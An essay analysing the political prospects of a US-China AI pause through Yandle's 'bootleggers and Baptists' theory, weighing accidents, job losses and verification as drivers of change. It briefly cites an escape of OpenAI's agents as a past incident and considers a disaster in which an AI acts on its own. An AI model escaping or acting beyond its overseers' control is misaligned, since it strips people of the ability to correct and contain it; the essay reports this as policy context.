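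Bruce Yandle argued that regulation tends to succeed when it has both moral supporters, whom he called Baptists, and supporters who profit from it, whom he called bootleggers. The Montreal Protocol, for example, had the support of DuPont, which expected to sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals. The campaign for an AI pause has many Baptists but few bootleggers. A company with a clear lead might profit from a freeze, as might the owners of existing data centres or the makers of monitoring equipment, but their gains would be small next to what Nvidia and investors in AI would lose. If Yandle is right, a strict pause would be hard to pass and even harder to maintain.

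Yandle says bootleggers care most about the details of regulation, such as whether rules are tougher on newcomers than on existing businesses. MIRI's draft would favour the owners of existing models in this way, and the export controls Amodei supports would hurt Anthropic's foreign rivals.

Opponents of a pause also have an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", probably a stronger one than its supporters have. Andreessen argues on moral grounds that delay leads to deaths, and the chip industry has sales to protect. The theory is almost too easy to apply, though. Yandle himself wrote that once people understand it, bootleggers and Baptists seem to "come out of the woodwork". Finding someone who profits from a rule doesn't prove that the profit caused the rule, and Yandle accepted that individuals and their ideas also change policy.

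### What could change people's positions?

Yandle expected the demand for regulation to shift when technology, costs or information changed. For AI, the most likely causes of such a shift are a serious accident, visible job losses and better verification.

The escape of OpenAI's agents helped persuade both Altman and Amodei to call for slower progress, so a more serious accident might persuade politicians. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario for a joint slowdown that begins after such a "warning shot". The ozone hole and mad cow disease also gave campaigners opportunities they had lacked for years.

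But accidents don't reliably lead to limits. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that required them to warn each other about nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to stop building reactors. The American and Chinese governments have already responded similarly to AI incidents by setting up a channel to report them. A disaster could speed up the race if each government blamed the other or decided that it needed stronger AI to defend itself. A lot would depend on whether investigators could show that an AI system had acted on its own, since an attack that looked like the work of foreign hackers would lead to sanctions instead.

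Far more people worry that AI will take jobs than that it will cause extinction, and unions could give the pause movement the supporters it lacks. Axios reports that Amodei sees opposition to data centres as largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, visible mass layoffs would spread that opposition from local communities to the whole country.

The same anxieties about jobs could lead to laws other than a pause. Amodei suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and possibly a universal basic income. Legislators could pass any of these without negotiating with China, and they would help a laid-off worker more than a halt to AI training would. Experience with trade suggests that Congress may also be slow. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated about two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, but broad tariffs on Chinese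 goods came only in 2018. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

Better verification could sway governments that fear cheating, but not one that sees no danger. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, and they discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper's 12 authors include both Chinese and Western researchers, which is mildly encouraging. China has relevant experience, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites there alongside Chinese regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path* proposes this arrangement as a precedent for AI, but warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to enforce even national law.

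Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says checking AI agreements may be workable, but with the lasting difficulties that inspections can expose a country's secrets, as in the dispute over the Baruch Plan, and that it is hard to prove something is not happening. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that similar worries about access and security will make even the present talks fragile.

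An accident and better verification may matter most if both happen. In the invented example, Washington accepts 1 to 4 and Beijing 2 to 5. If an accident moved Washington's range to 3 to 7 but Beijing's stayed the same, the two could agree on at most 5. If better verification extended Beijing's range to 7 but Washington still saw no danger and stayed at 1 to 4, they could agree on at most 4. If both happened, they could agree on as much as 7, which is enough to include the 6 that the pause movement wants.
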